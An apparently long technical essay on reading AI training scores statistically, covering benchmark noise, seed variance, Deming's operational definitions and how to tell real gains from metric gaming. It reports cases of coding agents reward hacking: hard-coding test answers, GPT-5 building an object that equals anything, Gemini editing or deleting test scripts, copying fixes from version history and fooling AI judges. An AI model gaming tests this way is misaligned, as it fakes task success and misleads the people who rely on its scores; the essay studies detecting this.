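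To be worth plotting, a benchmark needs to distinguish between models as well as have low noise, since a test on which every model gets the same score is perfectly steady. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of comparable models, divided by the group's mean score. They took small and larger models that an earlier project had trained on 25 different collections of text, and measured how often the small models ranked two collections in the same order as the larger ones. The ratio of signal to noise predicted this agreement with an $R^2$ of 0.626, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of whether its own answer passes, often raised the ratio substantially, for example from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. This improvement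 might not carry over to reinforcement learning, where a model can learn correct solutions that look nothing like the reference text.

Their data also give a rough idea of how long a baseline should be. They treated the spread of scores across 30 checkpoints as the true spread and estimated it from smaller samples of those checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints, the estimate was reliably within 20% of the true spread for 34 of 39 benchmarks and benchmark averages. With five, it was that close less than half the time on most of them. The result for 20 overstates the accuracy, because a sample of 20 shares most of its data with the pool of 30. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, 20 new ones would give an estimate that close about 78% of the time. The 20 to 30 points that hospital statisticians recommend therefore look like a minimum for training runs too.

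### Comparing models on the same questions

Two models that take the same test tend to find the same questions hard. When a developer subtracts one score from the other, much of the data noise cancels:

$$\operatorname{Var}[A-B] = \operatorname{Var}[A] + \operatorname{Var}[B] - 2\operatorname{Cov}[A,B].$$

This is called a paired comparison. Suppose an earlier checkpoint solves 300 of 500 tasks and a later one solves 315. An unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from different tasks, gives the three-point gain a standard error of 3.1 points and a z-score of about 1. The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, and 1.96 is the conventional threshold for significance. Now suppose the two checkpoints differ on only 45 tasks, of which only the later one solves 30 and only the earlier one solves 15. The paired z-score is $(30-15)/\sqrt{30+15}$, or 2.2. If they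 differed on 225 tasks, with 120 solved only by the later checkpoint and 105 only by the earlier one, the gain would still be three points but the paired z-score would be 1.

According to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a public leaderboard for open models had too few questions to support 11 of the 40 pairwise rankings examined, even with paired tests.

Averaging over several answers reduces the prediction noise, which pairing does not. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points with an unpaired test of single answers, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

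The same method settled a comparison between two training runs, A and B, that began from one checkpoint. B scored higher than A on SWE-Bench Verified throughout. When Wang resampled the 500 tasks separately for each run, A often came out ahead. Pairing the results task by task gave a z-score of 1.7 in B's favour, which is suggestive at best. Averaging each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5, which chance alone would produce about once in 2,000 comparisons.

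That jump is about the expected size, because the data noise in the difference between the runs was only about a sixth of the prediction noise in this experiment, so averaging over five checkpoints should multiply the z-score by a little over two. But if the model had learned a shortcut between the second and third checkpoints, averaging would have blurred the change. This doesn't matter for comparing two runs, but it makes it harder to tell when one of them changed.

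Wang points out that a training curve cannot reveal data noise, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. Suppose A and B each take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and give the same answers every time they take it. A gets 50 right and B gets 52. The number of correct answers on a different 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 5, so a gap of two could easily come from the choice of questions. The gap would still look reliable on a training curve, because B would be two points above A at every step.

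A control chart on a fixed test has the same weakness. It can detect that the model now does better on these 500 tasks, but it can't show whether the improvement extends to bugs in general, because its limits come from earlier checkpoints' scores on the same tasks. A model that had learned a trick for the 60 tasks from one project would still produce a valid signal.

Wang usually finds more prediction noise than data noise, even though most programming problems have the same outcome every time, because the comparison uses paired differences, in which most of the data noise cancels. In a single model's score, data noise is typically larger, which is why *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

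### Differences between training runs

A training run also depends on its random seed, the number that determines the order of the tasks and the sampling of the model's attempts. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce slightly different models. In most of the 2026 reports on reinforcement learning, the standard deviation between such runs is about one point or less. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent that develops machine-learning software ended with success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations for models trained to solve programming-contest problems of at most about 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. The starting checkpoint can matter as much as the model's size. In *PRIOR* (2026), the same reinforcement learning gave a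 standard deviation of 0.19 points from one checkpoint and 1.08 from another.

By this measure, the 12-point lead of the Qwen Team's unmonitored model on SWE-Bench Verified is much too large to be explained by the random seed. Its lead of less than four points on SWE-Bench Pro is less certain, since each score came from a single run.

However, nearly all these estimates come from three runs, which is too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 1.0 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.3.

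The figures also include noise from testing the finished models, which accounts for most of the variation on small tests. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.20 points in one model's average score over several mathematics tests, but 5.10 points on AIME, a 30-problem contest where each problem is worth 3.3 points. Much of the AIME variation probably has nothing to do with training, because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that an unchanged model's score on the 2024 AIME could vary by up to 15 points over 20 evaluations.

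Some training procedures are far less repeatable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught a model to reason in Greek by supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples, without a reward). Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or method they had interpreted, and larger than the ±3.4 points they attributed to the choice of test questions. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, also found large differences between runs when they trained an agent to operate websites. On their hardest task, the results fell into two clusters, and a run had about a 30% chance of falling into the worse one. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance and the sample of training data for up to 48%, while much of the rest came from differences between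 runs with the same seed and data. The study was small and covered only a handful of tasks, but it suggests that changing only the seed can miss most of the variation between runs.

Three-sigma limits make little sense for results that fall into two clusters. The Greek scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so the limits would span about 26 points and include the failed run. It would be more useful to treat that run as a special cause and investigate it. Its answers missed the required format 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and its score on logic problems had collapsed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide to reinforcement learning, similarly recommends checking for a changed software library or an altered script before blaming the seed when a result fails to reproduce. Wang also warns against using the spread between seeds as the standard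 for significance, since some seeds can make training fail.

Repeating whole runs is expensive. To detect a difference $\Delta$ between two recipes at the 5% level with 90% power (a 90% chance of noticing a real difference of that size), Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that each recipe needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, that comes to about 40 runs for a difference of 3.2 points, which they could not afford. With a standard deviation of one point, six runs would be enough to detect a difference of two.

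Even when the overall score is very repeatable, the behaviour behind it may differ. Zheng and colleagues trained some models with tests that used only small inputs, so that slow, brute-force programs could earn the full reward. They trained others with the complete tests, then evaluated both groups on the complete tests. At 32 billion parameters, the average pass rates were 61.7% and 61.6%, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.5 and 0.2 points. On the hard problems, though, programs from the first group ran out of time or memory in 17.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for the second. A chart of the overall pass rate could not have distinguished the two groups, whatever its limits.

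## Operational definitions of a genuine gain and of gaming

A program that solves small inputs by brute force and fails on large ones might be gaming the tests, or it might be an honest attempt that fell short. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) had to decide between these readings in *EvilGenie*, which measured how often coding agents cheat on hard programming problems. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded the answers to particular tests 2.1% of the time. Another 20.7% of its submissions were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that works through small inputs and returns a fixed guess for large ones. They classed these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. The agent's exploit rate (the share of its outputs that use a defined shortcut) was therefore 2.1%, or 22.8% if heuristic solutions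 count, and running more problems would not settle which figure is right.

### Deming's three parts

In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), Deming argued that adjectives such as "safe" and "reliable" mean nothing in business until someone defines them in statistical terms. He applied the same rule to any standard of "performance or capability". His example was a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". The label leaves unclear whether the blanket is half wool by weight, and if so at what humidity, and whether the figure describes this blanket or a month's production. It also leaves unclear whether a blanket qualifies if the bottom half is wool and the top half is something else. If every piece the size of a half dollar must contain some wool, the inspector still needs to know how many pieces to cut out.

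A claim that a model can repair software bugs also has to specify which programs it covers, how many attempts the model gets and what instructions it receives, because these choices change the score. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83% when models could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, although the models themselves had not changed.

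An operational definition settles such questions in advance. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), quoted in Ministry of Testing's *Operational Definition*, Deming gave it three parts: a test of the object, a criterion for judging the result, and a yes-or-no decision on whether the object met the criterion. Balanced Scorecard Institute's *Operational Definitions* applies these parts to the blanket. Wool must be evenly distributed and make up half the weight, an analysis of samples measures both, and the blanket passes if both conditions hold. "Evenly" still has no number attached, but two inspectors would now know what to measure.

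For the bug-repairing model, a definition of a genuine gain might look like this:

- **Criterion:** the new checkpoint repairs at least three percentage points more bugs than the baseline checkpoint.
- **Test:** each checkpoint makes one attempt at each of 500 bugs reported after the model's training data ended, without network access or version history, and tests that the model cannot see grade the result.
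- **Decision:** yes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the paired difference lies above three points, otherwise no.

The three-point minimum is needed because no two checkpoints are exactly equal, so a big enough evaluation will find a "significant" difference between any pair. Deming made the same point about treatments in experiments, and therefore wanted experts in the subject to state beforehand how large a difference would matter.

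Gaming needs a separate definition, since a checkpoint can fail this test without gaming the metric. Both definitions must also stay the same. In another passage from his book, quoted in *What are Operational Definitions Good For?*, Deming requires the "same meaning yesterday and today". Changing a definition partway through a run disrupts a control chart just as replacing the grader does.

### Joiner's list

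Wheeler passes on a list by the statistician Brian Joiner that is more specific than Goodhart's law. Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* gives the list as three things people can do under pressure to meet a target: improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. In its example, a factory has a quota of 10,000 widgets a month. A manager could distort the system by holding back widgets from a good month to count them in the next one, or distort the data by unpacking finished stock and running it past the automatic counter again.

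All three have counterparts in training. A model that gets better at tracing faults, and so repairs more bugs, improves the system. A model that looks up the published fix in the version history, as in *Maco-RL*, distorts the system, because the repaired program works but the pass no longer measures the ability to repair it. Distorting the data means making a faulty program register as a pass. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

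The distinction affects which reference score a developer needs. Rerunning untouched tests in a fresh environment will expose many distortions of the data, but it won't expose a fix copied from the version history, because the fix is correct. To catch a copied fix, the developer needs either a record of what the model did or tasks whose solutions the model cannot look up.

### What the usual tests count and miss

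The simplest way to detect gaming is to withhold some of the grading tests. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones probably fits the visible cases without solving the problem. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and found both false positives and false negatives. Some legitimate programs failed a single hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, visible and hidden, because the problem's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Some hard-coded programs failed the visible tests, so a developer who inspects only the passing attempts would miss them.

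Hidden tests can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes an experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a fuller set rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points and changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the weakness. A gap between visible and hidden results is therefore poor evidence of gaming unless it widens during training.

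*ImpossibleBench* makes honest success impossible, so every pass counts as cheating and nobody has to judge individual programs. Zhong and colleagues took existing coding tasks and had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a test that expected 4 might expect 5 instead, while in the "conflicting" version the tests required both values. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that neither the original fix nor an empty one would pass. They told the models to prioritize the instructions over the tests and to stop if the tests were flawed. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

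The *ImpossibleBench* score should be zero, which makes it convenient to plot, but it detects only shortcuts that can pass an incorrect test. Looking up the real fix does not raise the score, because the tests are written so that the real fix fails. The benchmark would therefore not detect the retrieval of solution files that the Qwen Team found in its training sessions.

The cheating rate also depends heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, and on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and call for a human cut it from 54% to 9%. The rate therefore means little unless the definition specifies the prompt. It also doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight newer models on nine problems with defective tests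 and found cheating rates between 2.5% and 77.5%, depending on the problem. On problems with sound tests, the rate was close to zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses a more flexible design, planting shortcuts in a range of environments so that software can detect with certainty whether a model has used them.

Other tests check whether a gain remains after the answers are reworded or the questions are replaced. Gupta and Joshi report a case where rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the increase in reward it had gained from training against a grader of reasoning steps. That portion presumably came from wording that the grader scored more highly. Writing new questions removes the benefit of having seen the old ones, but the new questions may be easier or harder, so earlier checkpoints have to answer them too.

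A gain in real ability should also carry over to related tasks to some extent. Testing for transfer can also reveal damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with faulty rewards reduced a small Llama model's accuracy on the ARC Challenge science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. But the test is easy to misread, because a model may learn something real that helps with nothing else, such as the conventions of one programming library, and shortcuts can transfer too, as the copying in *Maco-RL* did.

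The last common test is human preference, in which people compare answers from two checkpoints without knowing which is which. It measures something chatbot developers directly care about, and no set of hidden tests can replace it for a poem or a letter. But people can only judge what they notice, and Wang and colleagues list length, politeness and agreement with the user among the traits that optimisation tends to exaggerate. Replacing people with a stronger AI model doesn't guarantee a reliable judgement either. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained against a judge that reasons before it gives a score. The models' creative writing won 89.6% of comparisons on a public benchmark, and it had also fooled the stronger judge meant to be the independent check.

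### Correct answers obtained the wrong way

In one *EvilGenie* session, Google's Gemini agent modified the testing script before its final run, but the program it submitted was also correct by the original script. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking. It would not count under a definition based on outcomes, where gaming means passing the altered tests and failing the real ones.

Gomez chose the act-based definition before analysing any data. Editing the test files or hard-coding an answer counted as hacking even if the solution later proved correct, and separate validators judged correctness. This works better for a control chart because tampering and correctness can be plotted as separate series. A model might be getting better at programming while also overwriting its tests more often, and a single verdict on each attempt would hide one of these trends.

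Even an act-based rule needs interpretation. In six other sessions Gemini deleted the testing script after writing a correct solution, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to training that taught it to tidy up its own files. Their automatic detector flagged these deletions, which they then put in a separate category. When graders use a scale, the hard cases fall in the middle. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs an AI judge to score from 0 for a genuine attempt to 10 for pure manipulation, with a middle band where it is unclear whether correctness is "incidental or engineered". *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) is stricter, and its true reward requires a complete and sound process as well as the right answer. A lucky guess with invented reasoning therefore fails, which makes sense for a mathematics tutor but less sense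 for a program that uses only the final number.

### Formatting, leaked questions and popular styles

Better formatting can raise a score a lot. Automatic graders of mathematics often reject correct answers. In one audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of the grading errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation. A model that learns to write its answers the way the grader expects will score higher without knowing any more mathematics. This is a genuine gain if other software has to read the answers, but not if the intended ability is mathematical reasoning. A developer can estimate how much of a score increase comes from formatting by regrading old and new answers with a more tolerant checker.

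Leaked questions are a different problem because the cause precedes the run. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The obvious explanation is contamination, meaning that the model's training text included the test questions and their solutions. If reinforcement learning then makes the model recall those solutions more reliably, its score rises. That rise would not count as gaming under any act-based definition, because the model only answered the questions, nor as a gain under a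 definition that requires fresh questions.

Sometimes a judge model and users like the same style. Suppose both prefer answers that begin with a short summary. For a general assistant, some of the resulting increase in score is a real improvement. For a model that gives medical advice, the increase may be irrelevant, and the developer has to measure accuracy separately from appeal, because splitting a judge's score into quality and bias takes a second measurement. Gupta and Joshi report a medical example where the written marking criteria were at fault. Even when a strong judge applied the criteria, other judges that did not use them preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

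### Random rewards and a Qwen model

In the most puzzling case, the reward had nothing to do with the answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward that was 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. This can't be metric gaming in the usual sense, because the average reward stays near one half whatever the model does. The held-out score rose while the training score stayed flat, whereas the usual worry is that the training score will rise without a gain in the held-out score.

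Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run any. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, and training raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. In a revised abstract, Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. With a limit of 20%, a token whose probability is 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability can exceed 1, but it can reach the lower limit. Clipping therefore restricts only decreases in that token's probability, so random updates can gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. The increase in code probably explains only part of the gain in accuracy. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, using code in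 every answer would have added only 11.5 points.

The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind measured their untrained models under poor conditions, though they concede that the prompts are not fully comparable. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the experiment, gives a baseline of 64.3% instead of 49.4%, which would reduce the gain from random rewards to 6.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much worse when its prompts followed a chat template, and that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the template.

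They consider contamination the main cause. When they trained the same model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random ones made training unstable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, but the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model had adapted to the format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the clipping and the contamination accounts. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, because an accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

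The latest evidence suggests that leaked questions don't explain all the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained such gains on synthetic problems with OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute. They trained two of its checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which checkpoint had written the answers, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. Since the training data were the same, the difference must come from the checkpoints. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, accuracy still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but hardly changed without it. They conclude that random rewards can bring out dormant capability, which the model has but does not yet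 use reliably. The largest figures are the best of 16 or 32 runs, so the averages better indicate what a developer should expect.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. These explanations are compatible, and leaked questions and a low starting score probably account for much of the Qwen result.

### Opposite verdicts on one run

Whether the Qwen model improved depends on what the developer wants to know. Here are two definitions that reasonable people might adopt, each with a minimum gain of five points:

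| | For using the model on well-known problems | For finding out whether it reasons better |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | More correct answers under the prompt that users will get | More correct answers to problems the model cannot have seen |
| Test | MATH-500 | AIME 2025, a contest later than the model's training data |
| Result with random rewards | +21.4 points | Between −0.4 and +4.5 points |
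| At least five points? | Yes | No |

Shao and colleagues give the AIME result as a range for all the rewards other than correct answers. The second verdict is weaker than it looks, because 4.5 points on AIME is little more than one problem. But a larger set of new problems would not make the two definitions equivalent. Shao and colleagues use the second definition in their revised abstract, where they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", but a school that wanted help with old competition problems could fairly use the first.

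### Can a finite test define an ability?

One objection is that a model could meet every criterion above and still lack the ability to repair software, because that ability extends to bugs nobody has written yet, while any test is a finite list. Deming accepted this premise in a 1975 paper that distinguished enumerative studies, which describe a particular batch, from analytic studies, which are meant to guide action on the process that will produce future batches. Testing every item completely answers an enumerative question, but it is inconclusive for an analytic one, because future conditions will differ and no statistical method can extrapolate to them.

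Deming still saw a use for testing. When a large airline wrote to him that nine of its aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions", he asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. He resolved to make the experts on his own projects specify beforehand the range of stress they would test, and to treat the results as valid only inside that range. He also wanted to know, before a study went far, how the client proposed to use the results. On this view, a definition only has to suit a stated purpose. A developer can check and act on a claim such as "Repairs more bugs in Python web projects of this size, without network access". People who know the subject have to judge whether the claim carries over to other software. In another of Deming's examples, railway engineers trusted two years of data on loads of iron ore because they had reason to expect the next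 year to be similar.

Unlike iron ore being weighed, a model in training may adapt to any definition that influences its reward or the choice of checkpoints. A fixed definition therefore tends to become less useful over time, but changing it means that earlier and later points on the chart are no longer comparable. Amazon had a similar problem when it measured its product selection by the number of new product pages. According to Commoncog, teams added pages for products few people wanted, and the company revised the measure three times, ending with the share of page views where the product was in stock and ready for two-day delivery. AI developers have an advantage over Amazon because they can run a revised test on their saved checkpoints and redraw the whole chart.

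## Why a signal in the score does not reveal its cause

Definitions like these take work to apply, because someone has to write fresh bugs or read through the model's sessions. The score comes with every checkpoint at little extra cost, so it would be convenient if the curve alone showed whether a gain was genuine. In general it can't, for a simple reason:

1. Every rule for reading a control chart is a calculation on scores. How often the rule returns a given verdict therefore depends only on the probability distribution of the series of scores.
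2. Real learning and metric gaming can produce series of scores with the same distribution.
3. For such a pair of runs, any rule returns the verdict "gaming" equally often for both.

A rule that flagged 90% of the gamed runs in such a pair would also flag 90% of the honest ones. The rates of missed gaming and false alarms always add up to 100%, as they would for a coin toss. Adding run rules or training a neural network on thousands of old curves would not help. Statisticians call this a failure of identification because even unlimited data of this kind would not show which runs were gamed.

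When the two distributions partly overlap, the lowest possible sum of the error rates is $1 - TV$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With a distance of 0.3, even the best rule has an average error rate of 35%.

The claim that a chart's result depends only on the scores is hard to dispute. A developer who also looks at the length of the sessions or the commands in them is using more than the score. The argument therefore depends on whether learning and gaming can produce the same scores.

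### Two runs with the same curve

Suppose that, for some class of bugs, a model has one method that always passes the tests and another that always fails. Let $p$ be the probability that it uses the passing method. If each attempt gets a weight of its reward minus the average reward, the average update raises the log-odds of the passing method by $\eta p(1-p)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the updates. The pass rate then grows at

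$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p^2 (1-p)^2.$$

In run A, the passing method is to trace the fault and repair it. In run B, it is to copy the published fix from the version history. With $\eta = 0.2$ and a starting probability of 1%, both runs follow the same course:

| Training step | 0 | 257 | 417 | 474 | 541 | 607 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in both runs (%) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
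| Bugs that the model worked out itself, run A (%) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Bugs that the model worked out itself, run B (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In real runs, a shortcut and an honest method seldom start out equally likely, and most runs contain some of each. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the curves can match, and near matches do occur. Zheng and colleagues' two groups of models had almost the same pass rate, although one group wrote less efficient programs.

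The table also shows why a sudden rise is weak evidence of cheating. The pass rate takes 474 steps to climb from 1% to 10% and only another 133 to reach 90%, because the training algorithm can't strengthen a method that the model hardly ever tries. This applies whether the method is correct or a shortcut.

### Sudden learning and slow gaming

A sudden jump in the score can come from real learning as well as from cheating. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language models on families of programming problems that the starting model could not solve even in many attempts. When every attempt scores zero, none is better than average and the model has nothing to learn from, so they used techniques such as a warm-up phase with partial credit for individual tests. After a long stretch of almost no reward, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The models also did well on new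 problems from the same families and on problems that recombined the skills, though they remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution. We can call the gain genuine because of this transfer, which the training curve does not show.

A flat score can hide steady progress. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on algorithmic tasks. While performance was flat, the networks were slowly learning which parts of the input to attend to, and performance jumped afterwards. The scoring rule can also create a jump. If a task has twenty steps and the model must get all of them right to pass, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 98% raises the pass rate from 12% to 67%.

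Gaming can be sudden too. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, studied teachers in Chicago who altered their pupils' answer sheets, and whose classes' scores leapt for a year as a result. With cases from earlier sections, that gives an example of every combination:

| | Genuine | Gamed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Sun and colleagues' models go from almost no reward to nearly perfect accuracy | Chicago classes' scores leap after teachers alter the answer sheets |
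| **Gradual** | Wu and colleagues' model improves steadily on freshly generated arithmetic when correct answers earn the reward | The Qwen Team's unmonitored model passes more tests while relying increasingly on shortcuts |

Scores can also lose their meaning slowly across a whole industry. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says that the benchmark provided a strong signal of progress after its release in 2024 but has since become unreliable, because its tests are flawed and its tasks have leaked into training data. METR's *Notes*, a list of research updates from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the recent AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers have many reasons to reject a working fix, and a model can benefit from leaked data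 without doing anything improper, so this is not quite gaming. Even so, it may be that no single point on a chart of those scores looked suspicious.

### How much evidence is there in a jump?

A jump in the score cannot prove gaming, but it is evidence of gaming if gamed runs jump more often than honest ones. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of that evidence.

Imagine a developer whose past runs contain 100 changes in the pass rate that investigators have traced to a cause. Gaming caused 20 and real learning caused 80. Six of the gamed changes (30%) and eight of the genuine ones (10%) came as a jump of at least ten points between neighbouring checkpoints. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a jump occurs under gaming than under learning, is 3. For the next jump,

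$$\frac{P(\text{gamed}\mid\text{jump})}{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{jump})} = \frac{20}{80}\times\frac{30\%}{10\%} = \frac{3}{4},$$

so the probability of gaming is 3/7, or 43%. The jump has doubled the developer's suspicion, but real learning is still the likelier explanation. The answer also depends heavily on the base rate. If gaming caused only 2% of all changes, the same jump would mean a 6% chance of gaming, and if it caused half of them, 75%.

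A gradual rise is weak evidence against gaming. In this example, 14 of the 86 gradual changes came from gaming, so the absence of a jump lowers the probability of gaming only from 20% to 16%.

The likelihood ratio can't be calculated from the score alone. Someone had to read logs or run hidden tests to find out which of the 100 past changes were gamed. The ratio also won't stay at 3 for long. A developer who stops and repairs every run with a jump will be left mostly with shortcuts that spread slowly, and a different model or reward will have different shortcuts. I would not rely on figures from one training project in the next without checking them.

 

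In a few cases the score alone is enough to establish gaming, because honest work could not have produced it. One example is a pass on one of *ImpossibleBench*'s contradictory tasks. Similarly, if a tenth of a benchmark's tests reject every correct solution, a model can score above 90% only by gaming them. Ordinary training scores rarely have a known ceiling like this.

### What Jacob and Levitt added to the scores

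Chicago's schools had the same problem as the developer, because either an exceptional teacher or a dishonest one could produce a very large gain in a class's annual test scores. Jacob and Levitt therefore combined two kinds of evidence.

The first was the pattern of gains over time. Real learning should mostly last, but altered answer sheets teach the pupils nothing, so the same pupils should do badly the following year. For each class they calculated

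$$\text{SCORE} = (\text{rank}_t)^2 + (1-\text{rank}_{t+1})^2,$$

where $\text{rank}_t$ is the percentile rank of the class's gain in the year in question, from 0 to 1, and $\text{rank}_{t+1}$ is the rank of the same pupils' gain a year later. A class that ranked at 0.98 and then at 0.05 gets 1.86. One that ranked at 0.98 and then made an average gain gets 1.21.

The other evidence came from individual answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of answers on many sheets, so Jacob and Levitt looked for improbable blocks of identical answers and unusually strong correlations between pupils' answers within a class. They also looked for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In honest classes, suspicious answers and short-lived gains should be largely unrelated, but the classes with the most suspicious answers were far more likely to have short-lived gains. From this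 excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes a test of a method that uses students' answer patterns to identify classes where teachers had likely cheated. In 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classes under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the classes identified as likely cheats, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains. Both groups had looked impressive on the original test, but the method had distinguished them before the retest.

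In the invented example, suppose the session logs contain signs of copying in 90% of gamed jumps and 2% of genuine ones. Of the 14 jumps, an average of 5.4 gamed and 0.16 genuine ones would then show signs of copying. A jump with such signs therefore has a 97% chance of being gamed, compared with 43% when only the jump is known. Checking answer patterns can still miss a teacher who changed a few scattered answers, which is one reason why the Chicago estimate is a minimum.

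### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A recent case shows how hard it is to interpret a signal without such evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one looks up the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms:

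$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t.$$

OpenAI's figures give the loss (lower is better) of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same held-out code from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two connected straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

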